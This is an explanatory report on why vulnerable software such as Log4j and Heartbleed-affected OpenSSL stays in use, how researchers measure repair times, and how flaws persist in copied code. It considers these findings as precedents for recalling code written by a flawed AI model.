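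Veracode's sample is biased too, since its customers pay to have their software checked and are probably more careful than average. Even so, 32% of the applications used Log4j 1.2, which has had no support since August 2015. These applications were mostly safe from Log4Shell, because Log4j 1 has no lookups and is open to a related attack only in an unusual configuration. But researchers have found seven other serious flaws in Log4j 1 since support ended, and Apache will not fix them.

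Another 3.8% of the applications used version 2.17.0, which was the newest release for only ten days in December 2021. Their developers probably installed it during the emergency and then did not update Log4j for almost two years. These applications outnumbered those still vulnerable to Log4Shell.

Counting exposed servers would measure the danger most directly, but Log4Shell is harder to test for than Heartbleed. A server with Heartbleed reveals the flaw in its reply to a harmless message. To find Log4Shell from outside, a researcher has to guess which text the program logs, place an expression there and wait for the server to contact another machine. If no contact comes, the flaw may still be present, because a firewall may have blocked the connection or the vulnerable copy may be on an internal computer that only receives the logs later. A tool that checks only the version number can make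 the opposite error, because some operators who could not upgrade deleted the one file in Log4j that performs JNDI lookups, and their copies still look vulnerable.

Surveys of running software are less specific. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reports known exploitable vulnerabilities in 59% of Java services in use, but that figure covers all such flaws, not just Log4Shell. Individual break-ins at least confirm that some exposed servers remain. *BO Team Used Log4Shell to Breach a Russian Developer* (Reyes, 2026) describes the security company Kaspersky's finding that the hacking group BO Team breached a software developer through an unpatched copy of vCenter, a program for managing virtual machines, and from there reached the server where the developer built and digitally signed its software. Anyone who controls such a server may be able to send malicious code to all of the developer's customers,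 so one forgotten copy of Log4j can matter more than thousands of others.

### Why old versions stay in use

Developers often pin a dependency, naming one exact version so that every build gives the same result. Pinning is sensible, but somebody has to revisit the choice. Veracode found in earlier research that in 79% of cases developers never updated a package after adding it. Moving to a safe version of Log4j 2 does not normally break anything, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the delay. More often, nobody is responsible for updating it. Sonatype points out that managers reward new features over maintenance, and that security scanners produce long lists of CVEs without much guidance on which to fix first.

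Responsibility is even less clear for a transitive dependency. The clinic's developer never chose log4j-core and may assume that Reminder's maintainer is keeping it updated. Reminder's maintainer may assume that Mailer's maintainer is doing so. In a large company, several teams can share one program, and finding out who should make the update may take longer than making it.

An abandoned package can stop a fix altogether. If Mailer's maintainer has moved on, Mailer will never have a release that uses the safe Template, and everyone who depends on Mailer must override the version of Template it uses or replace Mailer. Replacing an abandoned package can be a lot of work. Moving from Log4j 1 to Log4j 2 often means changing the code that calls it, so many developers have stayed on the last release of the old series. The same has happened with commons-lang, a collection of Java utilities. Version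 2.6 has a flaw that the maintainers fixed only in version 3, which is incompatible with it. In the months after the fix came out, 99.88% of the downloads that Sonatype counted were still of 2.6.

Sonatype and HeroDevs, a company that sells patches for unsupported software, estimate that 5–15% of the packages in companies' programs no longer have support. They also attribute more than 619 million downloads in 2025 to unsupported packages affected by Log4Shell, but this figure is less convincing because it is twice Sonatype's own total for all Log4j downloads that year. The two figures must cover different packages.

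Flaws can also come back after a repair. Suppose a company's template for new projects specifies log4j-core 2.14. The developers patch all forty of the company's programs in December 2021 but forget the template. In March somebody uses it to start another program, which is vulnerable from its first day. Sonatype describes companies bringing risky packages into new projects this way while still removing them from old ones, but it does not measure how often this happens.

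Sonatype also argues that AI coding tools add to the problem. Models learn from existing code, in which old versions are common, so they may suggest a version that was popular years ago instead of one that is safe today. Sonatype doesn't count the vulnerable Log4j versions that models have added, so the size of this effect is unknown. The same mechanism would matter in a code recall, because replacing a flawed model's code would leave in place any later code that people or models had based on it.

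### Should registries delete flawed versions?

Maven Central still provides the vulnerable versions of Log4j to any build tool that requests them. Removing them would end those downloads in a day, and any developer whose build then failed would quickly find out why.

Ilkka Turunen, Sonatype's field chief technology officer, argued against removing the flawed versions in January 2022. He told IT Pro that some users have good reasons to build older software, and that the law sometimes requires them to be able to. He thought removal could do more harm than the flaw. For example, a hospital might need to make an urgent correction to a program that calculates drug doses, and find that the program no longer builds because it depends, four levels down, on a version of Log4j that has been removed. Its developers would have to fix that dependency before they could release the correction.

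Deletion would also not affect programs already in use or the copies that companies keep in their own repositories. Some developers would probably look for the missing file elsewhere and could get a copy that had been tampered with.

Sonatype prefers that each company block flawed versions in its internal repository and fail any build that introduces one. A team that must use an old version can get an exception with an end date and a named person responsible for it. This lets people who know what the software does make the decision. Sonatype sells tools for this, but the advice is sound for companies prepared to follow it. However, the companies still downloading vulnerable versions are likely to have the fewest such controls.

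A public registry could refuse to serve a dangerous version unless the project's files explicitly accept the risk. Developers could still build old software, but nobody would get the flawed version without knowing. Automatic builds that use that version would fail until someone added the acceptance, so the registry would have to give long notice. That disruption would be hard to justify for most flaws. The case is much stronger for Log4Shell, because it has the highest possible severity rating, its fix rarely breaks anything, and developers have had five years to deal with it.

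### What the response cost, and how long it may last

The Review Board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals and published its findings in July 2022, seven months after the disclosure. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from Log4Shell, roughly a year of full-time work for 16 people. Such work delayed other important tasks, including the response to other vulnerabilities, and contributed to burnout among security staff.

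Much of the effort went into finding out where Log4j was. Anyone can download it without registering, so Apache had no list of users to warn, and many organisations had no inventory of where they used it. CISA had to compile a public list of affected products with help from researchers and manufacturers. The organisations that coped best already knew which of their systems used Log4j and had people ready to act, but the Board found few of them. The same preparation would help with later flaws in Java software, such as Java4Shell, which attackers were already trying to exploit in November 2026, according to *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026).

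The Board was somewhat surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure. It was cautious about this conclusion because reporting was mostly voluntary and many organisations did not record which flaw an attacker had used. The rush to patch may have prevented a good deal of damage, but nobody can tell how much without better records.

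The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer", which would mean until at least the end of 2031. The download figures are consistent with this estimate but cannot confirm it, because the copies most likely to last that long are in programs that nobody rebuilds.

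## What pattern does the removal of a flaw follow?

Operators removed Heartbleed from most affected websites within weeks, but then progress almost stopped. Statisticians describe this pattern with a survival curve, a method developed to follow patients after a diagnosis. Here it shows the share of flawed copies still in place after a given time. For a code recall, the curve's shape shows separately how fast ordinary repairs happen and how many copies owners hardly ever repair.

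### Removal at a constant rate

The simplest survival curve assumes that owners remove the same fraction of the remaining copies every day. With 1,000 copies and a rate of 10% a day, they remove 100 copies on the first day, 90 on the second and 81 on the third. The general formula is:

S(*t*) = e^(−*kt*)

Here S(*t*) is the share still in place after *t* days, e is a constant of about 2.718, and *k* is the removal rate. When *k* is small, it is close to the fraction of remaining copies removed each day, so a *k* of 0.05 means about 4.9% a day. The half-life, the time it takes for half of the remaining copies to disappear, is ln 2 / *k*, or about 0.693 / *k*, which is about 14 days for a *k* of 0.05. The half-life is constant, so going from 1,000 copies to 500 takes as long as going from 500 to 250.

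The Heartbleed flaw provides a test. Two researchers at Kudelski Security, writing as meatwad and @bl4ckt0ts, published counts from four daily scans of the whole public internet in *Heartbleed* (2014). The scans began three days after the flaw was announced and tested every server that answered on the standard port for encrypted web pages.

| Date (2014) | Vulnerable machines | Fall since the day before |
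|---|---|---|
| 10 April | 1,762,470 | – |
| 11 April | 1,598,619 | 9.3% |
| 12 April | 1,501,848 | 6.1% |
| 13 April | 1,465,879 | 2.4% |

The first and last counts give *k* = ln(1,762,470 / 1,465,879) / 3, or about 0.061 a day, which means a half-life of about 11 days. At that rate, about 44,000 vulnerable machines would have remained after 60 days, and none by the end of November 2014.

The daily falls already suggested that the rate was not constant, because a constant rate would have produced the same percentage fall each day. Some of the slowdown may be due to the weekend of 12 and 13 April. The number of servers answering the scan also fell by almost 2% over the four days, so some of the machines that disappeared from the count may have been offline rather than patched.

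Later counts show that the slowdown was real. Durumeric and colleagues found that 1.9% of encrypted web servers were still vulnerable on 4 June. The Kudelski scans had found about 29 million encrypted web servers, so 1.9% would be about 550,000 machines. At the constant rate, about 60,000 would still have been vulnerable that day. Different scanning methods are unlikely to explain this ninefold gap, since both teams had put the vulnerable share at about 6% in the first days.

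One later count fits the prediction, but probably by coincidence. Robert Graham found 318,239 vulnerable systems on 8 May, and the formula gives about 316,000, but his scan seems to have missed many machines. Shodan still listed 238,000 vulnerable systems in November 2015, a year after the formula's prediction had reached zero.

### Quick owners and slow owners

A better formula adds a residual share, *p*, for the copies that remain once the curve has flattened:

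S(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*kt*)

The curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to certificate revocations after Heartbleed has almost exactly this form, with *p* at about 0.83. For the vulnerable servers, *p* was much lower, at about 0.32 (the June share of 1.9% divided by the 6.0% in the first scan). With that value, the first and last Kudelski counts give a half-life of about a week for the other 68%. The formula matches the June count only because *p* was calculated from it. It also smooths out the sudden falls when large hosting companies patched.

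Such a curve can arise even if no owner slows down. Suppose 1,000 computers have a flaw. The owners of 700 repair 10% of their computers that still have the flaw each day, perhaps because they have automatic updates and staff who check them. The owners of the other 300 repair 0.1% a day.

| Day | Quick owners' machines | Slow owners' machines | Total | Repaired the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
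| 0 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 244 | 297 | 541 | 4.6% |
| 30 | 30 | 291 | 321 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 1 | 283 | 284 | 0.1% |

The overall repair rate falls from 7% a day to 0.1% because the quick owners finish repairing their machines. Half the machines are safe within 12 days, but more than a quarter are still vulnerable after two months. Anyone who measured only the first week would badly underestimate how long the repairs would take.

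There is good evidence that owners differ this much. Java projects that used Dependabot updated about ten times as fast as those that didn't. After Heartbleed, some operators patched within hours, while others did nothing for weeks after a direct warning.

Treating the residual share as permanent is an approximation, since slow owners do repair or retire some machines. If Shodan's count of Heartbleed systems really fell by only 14% in the five years to November 2020, and the removal rate was constant, the half-life had lengthened from 11 days to about 23 years. That exact figure is unreliable, but the approximation would be nearly right for most practical purposes.

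### Current repair times

Heartbleed was a single flaw with exceptional publicity. To study flaws more broadly, most researchers use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have used. It had about 1,500 entries in February 2026, out of more than 320,000 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers.

The credit-rating company Moody's used internet scans by its affiliate Bitsight to examine about 9,500 of the organisations it rates (*Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region*, 2026). Half of the flaws in CISA's catalogue were no longer visible in the scans 87 days after Bitsight first saw them. The median was 59 days for flaws used in ransomware attacks and 107 days for flaws outside the catalogue. Moody's published these figures in April and repeated the 87 and 107 days in an October report. The October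 figures are not a new measurement, because that report uses data from February (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026).

Attackers are often faster than this. Moody's cites an estimate by the security firm Flashpoint that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed use in an attack fell from 115 days in 2024 to 44 days in 2025.

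*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), an earlier study of Bitsight's data on more than a million organisations, found much longer median repair times of 174 days for flaws in the catalogue and 621 days for others. The difference does not necessarily mean that repairs have become twice as fast since then, because Moody's counted only flaws that Bitsight had first seen in the previous two years, whereas Edwards's data included very old ones such as Heartbleed. The organisations that Moody's rates are also unusually large, and Edwards found that larger organisations repair flaws faster.

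The US telecommunications company Verizon measures how many software flaws organisations finish repairing. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that about 13,000 organisations had fully repaired only 26% of their flaws from CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. According to CPO Magazine, organisations had partially repaired another 58%, which leaves 16% with no recorded repair. If a flaw affects 200 servers, a partial repair could presumably mean that anywhere from 1 to 199 of them were patched.

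The 43 days cannot be the median for all of these flaws if organisations had completed only 26% of the repairs, because the median is the time by which half are complete. The figure probably covers only completed repairs or counts individual machines, so it is not comparable with Moody's 87 days.

Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, has published part of a survival curve in which each case is one flaw on one system. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of cases in 2025 were still open 28 days after CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, up from 27% in 2024. The curve flattened at about 9%. Putting *p* = 0.09 and S(28) = 0.35 into the formula gives a half-life of about 15 days for the cases that owners do close. This calculation illustrates the formula but doesn't test it, because it uses two figures to find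 two unknowns.

With these values, speed makes little difference in the long run. Doubling the half-life to 30 days would raise the share still open after a year only from 9.00% to 9.02%. Halving *p* would reduce that share to 4.5%. In a code recall, an AI system that wrote replacements faster would mainly shorten the half-life. Reducing *p* would require finding unrecorded code and getting owners who had ignored earlier warnings to act.

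Moody's has some evidence that slow repairs account for most of the harm. Industries in which more organisations left exploited flaws unrepaired for at least 45 days later had more security incidents, but an industry's average repair speed had no clear relationship with its breaches. An attacker needs only one way in, and in a typical month more than a quarter of the organisations had a flaw from the catalogue that had been visible for over a year. Other differences between industries may also contribute to this pattern.

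The number of cases left open can grow even as their percentage falls. Qualys recorded 68.7 million cases in the first of the four years it studied and 527.3 million in the last. The number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million, but their share of all cases fell from about 45% to 35%. Abbasi argues that only automatic repair can keep up with this growth. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and some of the increase may come from a growing catalogue and more thorough scanning.

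### Counting unfinished repairs

Some flaws are still open when a study ends, so nobody knows how long their repair will take. Leaving them out makes repair look faster than it is.

Suppose a researcher follows ten vulnerable servers. The owners repair four on day 10 and two more on day 30. Another two join the study late, so the researcher has watched them for only 20 days when it ends. The last two are still vulnerable after 100 days. The median time for the six finished repairs is 10 days, but this figure leaves out the two slowest servers.

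Edwards used a standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time owners make repairs, the researcher calculates what fraction they repaired of the servers still open and under observation. On day 10, owners repaired four of ten, so 60% remained open. The two late arrivals dropped out of the calculation after day 20, leaving four servers. On day 30, owners repaired two of those four, which halved the open share from 60% to 30%. That share first fell below half on day 30, so the median is 30 days instead of 10.

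The method uses the fact that the late arrivals survived for at least 20 days, and assumes that they would then have fared like the others. That assumption could fail if, for example, the companies with the worst security blocked the researcher's scans and dropped out of the data.

Researchers also have to decide when to count a flaw as repaired. Moody's treats a flaw as closed if Bitsight does not detect it for 15 days, and as open if Bitsight detected it within 60 days of its latest scans. A server that was switched off or moved behind a firewall would therefore count as repaired. This would be a serious weakness in a recall, because faulty code on an internal server could still corrupt a company's records.

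How slow repair appears also depends on when measurement starts. Bitsight didn't begin checking for one 2020 Microsoft Exchange flaw until September 2023. By then the quick owners had patched it, and Edwards found that none of the remaining cases met CISA's deadline. If researchers began measuring a recall years after the flawed model wrote its code, they would likewise see mostly slow owners and might wrongly conclude that repair had been slow from the start.

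### Why a backlog looks so old

The security company Detectify looked at the serious flaws that were open on a single day on the internet-facing systems of 1,293 customers. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that 86% of those in the United States were more than 90 days old, as were 92% in the United Kingdom and 97% in the Nordic countries. Because these figures count only flaws that were still open, they cannot show how often companies fix a flaw within three months.

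Suppose a company finds 100 serious flaws every month, and fixes 90 of them after ten days and the other ten after three years. After a few years, about 30 of the flaws that get fixed quickly are open on any given day, because each month's 90 stay open for only a third of a month. Another 360 open flaws are waiting for the three-year fix, and 330 of those are more than 90 days old. That is 85% of the 390 open flaws, even though the company fixes nine out of ten flaws within ten days.

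Old flaws dominate such a count because each one stays in it for so long. A flaw that lasts three years is over a hundred times as likely to be open on the chosen day as one that lasts ten days. Closing recent flaws quickly also raises the average age of those left open. This may partly explain why Nordic customers had the oldest backlog even though they had closed 31.9% of all the serious flaws ever found on their systems, compared with 20.7% in the United States and 18.6% in the United Kingdom.

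Detectify's customers were much slower than the company in the example. Consumer-goods companies closed 46.2% of serious flaws within 90 days of detection, technology companies 37.4%, and public bodies 8.3%. Rickard Carlsson, Detectify's chief executive, told Zorz that a security team in a public body may know what to change but find that another department owns the system, or that the system supports a service that cannot easily go offline.

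Some of these flaws may have been left open deliberately, for instance because the system will soon be retired or is protected in another way. Zorz suggests asking whether somebody decided to accept each old flaw. In a recall, a record of these decisions would show which code an owner had examined and kept, and which code nobody had looked at.

### Do deadlines help?

In November 2021, CISA created its catalogue and issued a directive requiring civilian federal agencies to fix every listed flaw by a set date. The deadline was usually one, two or three weeks, or six months for many older flaws. Other organisations could follow the dates voluntarily. Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive set no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

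A flaw can enter the catalogue only if it has a CVE number, attackers have tried to use it, and owners have some way to deal with it. Code from a flawed AI model would be hard to fit into this system because somebody would first have to identify individual faults, and faults in a program that a company wrote for its own use would rarely get CVE numbers.

Most organisations missed the deadlines. Edwards found that they repaired only 40% of the detected flaws in time. Federal agencies repaired 63% more flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, and the average difference was about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met the deadline in 53.6% of cases and other organisations in 34.2%. For 16 flaws, no organisation in the data met the deadline. Owners of systems with Heartbleed met its deadline 0.44% of the time, which is unsurprising because anyone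 likely to patch promptly had done so years before.

CISA's own figures suggest that deadlines also reduced the number of very slow repairs. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of listed flaws open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service. These organizations could see the same catalogue but did not have to obey the directive.

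The difference between 72% and 31% is the best available evidence that the obligation itself helped. It is not conclusive, because nobody assigned organisations to the two groups at random, and agencies also had a government dashboard showing their unrepaired flaws. CISA was also evaluating its own programme. These percentages do not show how many flaws were still open for more than 45 days.

Publicity alone seems to have had less effect on milder flaws. In Edwards's data, organisations repaired critical flaws in the catalogue 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

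On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 rules with a directive that CISA (2026) describes as a way to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer the rest. It has four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets at least three, agencies must remove it within three days, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, explains in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Agencies have longer to remove other flaws or can wait until the next system upgrade.

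If attackers are using an automatic tool to steal some of the data on an agency's public web server through a flaw in the catalogue, the agency has three days to fix it. The same flaw on an internal server meets only two of the criteria, so the agency has more time to fix it there. In the most dangerous cases, agencies must also check whether somebody broke in before the repair. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* explains that a patch does not generally remove an attacker who is already inside. The stolen keys that remained valid after Heartbleed were a similar problem.

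The three-day limit may be realistic if it applies to few flaws. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under it, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Butera said that agencies could meet the limit. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today.

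There are no compliance figures yet, because agencies have 180 days to prepare and the new time limits become binding on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, has set the same date for its matching rules. CISA was already demanding very fast repairs in late October, when it gave agencies only days to patch critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use (Federal News Network, *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs*, 2026).

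Three days is much shorter than current repair times. If owners repaired flaws at a constant rate with a half-life of 87 days, the median Moody's found for exploited flaws, they would repair about 2% of cases in three days. Repairing 95% in that time would require a half-life of about 17 hours. Automatic updates can work that fast on ordinary servers, but they don't help with a system that nobody has listed, or one that must stay online until its next scheduled outage.

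## What happens when flawed code was copied instead of installed?

Developers sometimes copy source code into their projects from other projects or websites instead of installing a package. Copied code rarely appears on any list of what a program contains.

Suppose the dental clinic's developer had copied the image reader's source files into the booking program instead of installing the package. The program would work just as well, but the clinic's copy would not change when the maintainers published version 2.4. The project's list of dependencies would not include the image reader, so Dependabot would not check it. The copied files might have no version number, or a wrong one if the developer had edited them. Only the clinic's developer could repair the copy, and would first have to remember where it came from.

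Code that an AI model writes into a project has the same gaps. It can be even harder to trace than copied code, because a model may write the same function differently each time, leaving no original to compare it with. Attempts to repair copied code are therefore the closest precedent for recalling AI-written code, which would probably be harder.

### Flaws that outlive the original's repair

Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (2022), use the term "orphan vulnerability" for a flaw that survives in copied code after developers have fixed it in another project. They searched World of Code, a research archive of nearly all public source code, for copies of a few files with known flaws.

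One file came from libpng, a library for reading PNG images, whose developers fixed a critical flaw in August 2017. The researchers collected 951 earlier versions of the file and looked for projects that had ever contained an exact copy of any of them. More than three years after the fix, the copies were in the following state:

| Current state of the file | Projects |
|---|---|
| Still one of the old versions | 63,441 |
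| Replaced with a fixed version | 458 |
| Changed in some other way | 20,274 |
| Removed | 28,376 |

The contrast between 63,441 and 458 exaggerates the neglect. Many of the projects were forks, which are copies of a whole project that people often make to propose one change and then abandon. Without forks, duplicates and projects inactive for 18 months, 1,457 remained. The 458 also exclude projects whose owners repaired the file in their own way. The researchers inspected ten of the files that had changed in some other way, and eight no longer had the flaw. If those ten were typical, about 16,000 more projects were safe. Even so, more than half of all the projects in the table still had an old version.

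The Heartbleed flaw was much less persistent in copied code. Seven years after the patch, 3,156 projects had a fixed version of the affected OpenSSL file and only 121 had a flawed one. Of the projects with a flawed version, 113 had been inactive since before the patch came out. Publicity probably explains much of the difference.

Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) repeated the search with 3,615 vulnerabilities, each of which the original developers had fixed by changing a single file. Other developers had copied 3,014 of these files, making 3,044,644 copies in about 719,000 projects, not counting ordinary forks. Owners had replaced 3.3% of the copies with a fixed version and changed another 2.3% in other ways. The remaining 94.4% were identical to a version from before the fix.

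That last figure is somewhat too high. The archive's data came from late 2021, but the list of vulnerabilities ran to November 2022, so some fixes did not exist when the data was collected. Two flaws in the date library Moment.js, with more than 17,000 copies each, have CVE numbers from 2022. The researchers also counted every version before a fix as flawed, although some may predate the flaw. Most of the projects also saw little activity, as 61% had ten or fewer recorded changes and 71% had a single author. A flawed file in an abandoned project, such as a student exercise, does little harm unless somebody copies it again.

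Of the copies that owners fixed, half were fixed in less than 80 days, but the average was 459 days, counted from the original fix or the date of copying, whichever was later. In projects that at least 100 GitHub users had bookmarked with a star, half of the repairs took more than three years. Popular projects may look slower because they stay active long enough to fix old flaws. A small project that does not fix a flaw quickly may never fix it, which leaves it out of the calculation. These times cover only finished repairs, so a typical flawed copy lasts far longer.

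Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus checked a sample of active projects that contained the flawed libpng file. Dependabot, an ordinary tool for reporting known flaws, had not reported this one in any of the sampled projects on GitHub, although it had reported other flaws in several of them.

### An insecure example that spread for fifteen years

Developers also copy passages of a few lines, which are harder to trace than whole files. Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues followed one such passage across GitHub in *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025). It uses Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, to create a small web server that sends visitors files from one folder.

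The code adds the path in the web address to the folder's name. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". If the clinic keeps its public pictures in /clinic/public and a visitor requests ../patients.csv, the server sends the patient list from /clinic. This kind of flaw is called path traversal. In 484 of the affected projects, an attacker could also crash the server by requesting a file that never ends.

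The oldest copy the researchers found dates from 2010, on a GitHub service for sharing short pieces of code. A commenter pointed out the flaw in 2012. Others raised it again in 2014 and 2018, and each time somebody replied that the code was safe. The researchers think those who called it safe had tested it with a web browser or with curl, a common command-line tool. Both normally remove the two dots before sending a request, so the attack seems to fail, but an attacker can use a program that leaves them in. Meanwhile the code had spread to Mozilla's documentation for developers, to programming courses, and to the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where one page containing it has more than 758,000 views.

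To find copies, the researchers searched GitHub for files that used the same built-in functions and found 40,546 projects. An automatic code checker flagged 8,397 files as possibly vulnerable. The researchers then tried to start each program in a sealed-off environment, placed a file of random text outside its public folder, and tried to fetch it through the server. The attack worked in 1,756 projects. The median severity score was 9.1 out of 10.

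They also asked eight chatbots, counting different settings of the same product separately, to write a simple file server, and repeated the request ten times with each. Of the 80 programs, 76 had the flaw. When the researchers asked the chatbots to make the code secure, 42 of the 80 revised programs were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 had the flaw. The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and are long out of date, so these rates are no guide to current models. The experiment cannot show whether the chatbots learned the flaw from these particular copies, since it is an easy mistake to make. But a model that has learned a flawed pattern can keep adding it to new projects while owners are removing it from old ones.

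### Do corrections reach the copies?

Anyone can comment on or correct code on Stack Overflow, so a warning can appear right beside the original. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) compared security-related code from the site with 1,305,820 free Android apps and found code it had classified as insecure in 196,403 of them, or 15%. A single snippet accounted for 180,388 of these apps. It turns off the check on a server's certificate, so an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network could pose as, say, the user's bank.

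Users had posted warnings under that snippet. Insecure snippets with warnings turned up in more apps than insecure snippets without them. The warnings probably did not encourage copying. Snippets with warnings also had more views, and a popular snippet attracts both more copying and more criticism. Some developers may also have copied the code before the warning appeared.

In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution* (2024), Jallow, Schilling and colleagues compared the edit histories of 1.5 million Stack Overflow snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They found outdated snippets in 2,109 projects, and no sign that any project had updated its copy after the original changed. Most of the missed edits did not matter for security, but 43 projects lacked a fix for a vulnerability or another bug.

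The researchers could reconstruct the order of events in 29 cases. In 17 of them, the project copied the code before anyone warned about it, and the warning came almost three years later on average. In the other 12, the warning had already been on the Stack Overflow page for an average of 495 days when the project copied the code. The search software project Apache Lucene-Solr copied a snippet for handling XML files in January 2012. The snippet had a flaw that could expose confidential data. Stack Overflow's users corrected it in March 2021, so Lucene-Solr's developers would have had to watch the page for nine years to see the correction.

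The original code often stays flawed too. Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, traced copies of 99 vulnerable C++ snippets from Stack Overflow to 2,859 GitHub projects. Many of the snippets they investigated were still uncorrected on Stack Overflow. They built a browser extension that warns people who view such code, which may prevent new copies but does nothing about existing ones. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier studies with newer Stack Overflow data. Four gave significantly different results, but Fischer and colleagues' findings about insecure encryption code held up. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users have the expertise to spot and fix such mistakes.

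### How to find the copies

Exact matching is the fastest way to search for copied code. Git, the system that stores most projects' histories, gives each file a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so Reid, Rahkema and Walden could look for copies in 173 million repositories without comparing the files themselves. But adding a single space to a file changes its hash. Searching for every past version of a file finds copies of older releases, but misses a function that somebody pasted into a file of their own. Code from Stack Overflow usually enters a project that way, as does much of the code that models write.

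Near-exact matching can find copies with small edits. For Java and C, Jallow and colleagues used a tool that reports passages of code that are more than 83% alike. Short passages often match by chance, so the researchers ignored snippets of fewer than ten lines. Even then, each matching passage of Java resembled about three different snippets on average, so they had to estimate which one the developer had used. The method can also mistake a repaired copy for a flawed one, because a fix that changes one line in twelve leaves the two versions about 92% alike. The comparison was also slow, taking about 17 weeks on four large servers to cover less than a ten-thousandth as many projects as World of Code contains.

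Functional matching looks at what the code does instead of how it is worded. Fischer and colleagues mapped which instructions in each function use the results of which others, then counted the instructions of each type and the connections between them. Renaming a variable does not affect these counts. To compare two pieces of code, they calculated:

similarity = Σ min(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) / Σ max(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

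Here *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the counts of item *i* in the two pieces, and a match required a similarity of at least 0.91. Suppose, ignoring the connections, that a snippet has three function calls, two reads and one return, and a copy adds one instruction that uses the same data. The similarity is 6/7, or about 0.86, so the search misses the copy. In short code, one extra instruction can be enough to prevent a match. Very different pieces of short code can also have identical counts, so the researchers required fixed values and the names of security functions to match too.

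The functions in the snippet that turns off certificate checks are mostly empty, which left nothing to count, so the researchers identified the snippet by the functions' names. An app whose developer had independently written the same empty functions would therefore count as containing a copy. The figure of 180,388 apps is good evidence of how many had the flaw, but weak evidence that the code came from Stack Overflow.

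Testing how a program behaves, as Akhoundali and colleagues did by attacking it, can find a flaw however the code is written. But the program has to run, and 3,908 of the 8,397 flagged files did not start automatically. The researchers examined the 30 most popular of these by hand and found that nine were vulnerable. If that share held for the rest, the search missed nearly 1,200 flawed programs at this step alone.

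In a recall, a behaviour test could find only the kinds of fault people already knew about. To deal with others, searchers would have to find all the code the model wrote. They could not do that reliably by matching code without an original to compare it with, so they would depend on records of which code came from the model.

### What owners did when researchers told them

Finding the path traversal flaw and writing fixes for it was easier than getting projects to fix it. Akhoundali and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a patch for each project, and 1,600 patches passed their automatic checks. Yet only 63 projects fixed the flaw, which is 14% of the 464 that received full details and less than 4% of the 1,756 in which the attack had worked.

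Most owners never received the details. A public message to one project could show attackers what to look for in the others, and contacting 1,756 owners privately would have taken too long, so the researchers eventually limited their reports to projects with more than five stars and some activity in the past year.

The researchers contacted the owners of 31 very popular projects privately, and 13 fixed the flaw. Another 433 projects received a pull request, a public proposal to change the code that the owner can accept with a few clicks. Owners accepted 46 and fixed the flaw their own way in four more cases. About 360 requests had no recorded decision, far more than were declined. Some of the owners who declined said they used the code only for development or testing, and one said the project was no longer maintained. Two mistook the report for spam, which is understandable when one account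 sends hundreds of similar messages. Owners also had good reason to be wary of a patch from a stranger, particularly one that an AI model had written.

Other researchers who reported flaws in copied code had very different results:

| Researchers | Projects they told | Projects that fixed the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus | 82 active projects with the old libpng file | 8 (10%), within about two weeks |
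| Akhoundali and colleagues | 433 projects, by public pull request | 50 (12%) |
| Akhoundali and colleagues | 31 very popular projects, privately | 13 (42%) |
| Reid, Rahkema and Walden | Popular projects with a published security policy | Half, within a month |
| Jallow and colleagues | 43 popular projects, mostly privately | 33 (77%) |

Verdi and colleagues also notified the projects they had found, and some but not all fixed the flaws, according to The Register's *Surprise! Copying crummy code from Stack Overflow leads to vulnerable GitHub jobs* (2019).

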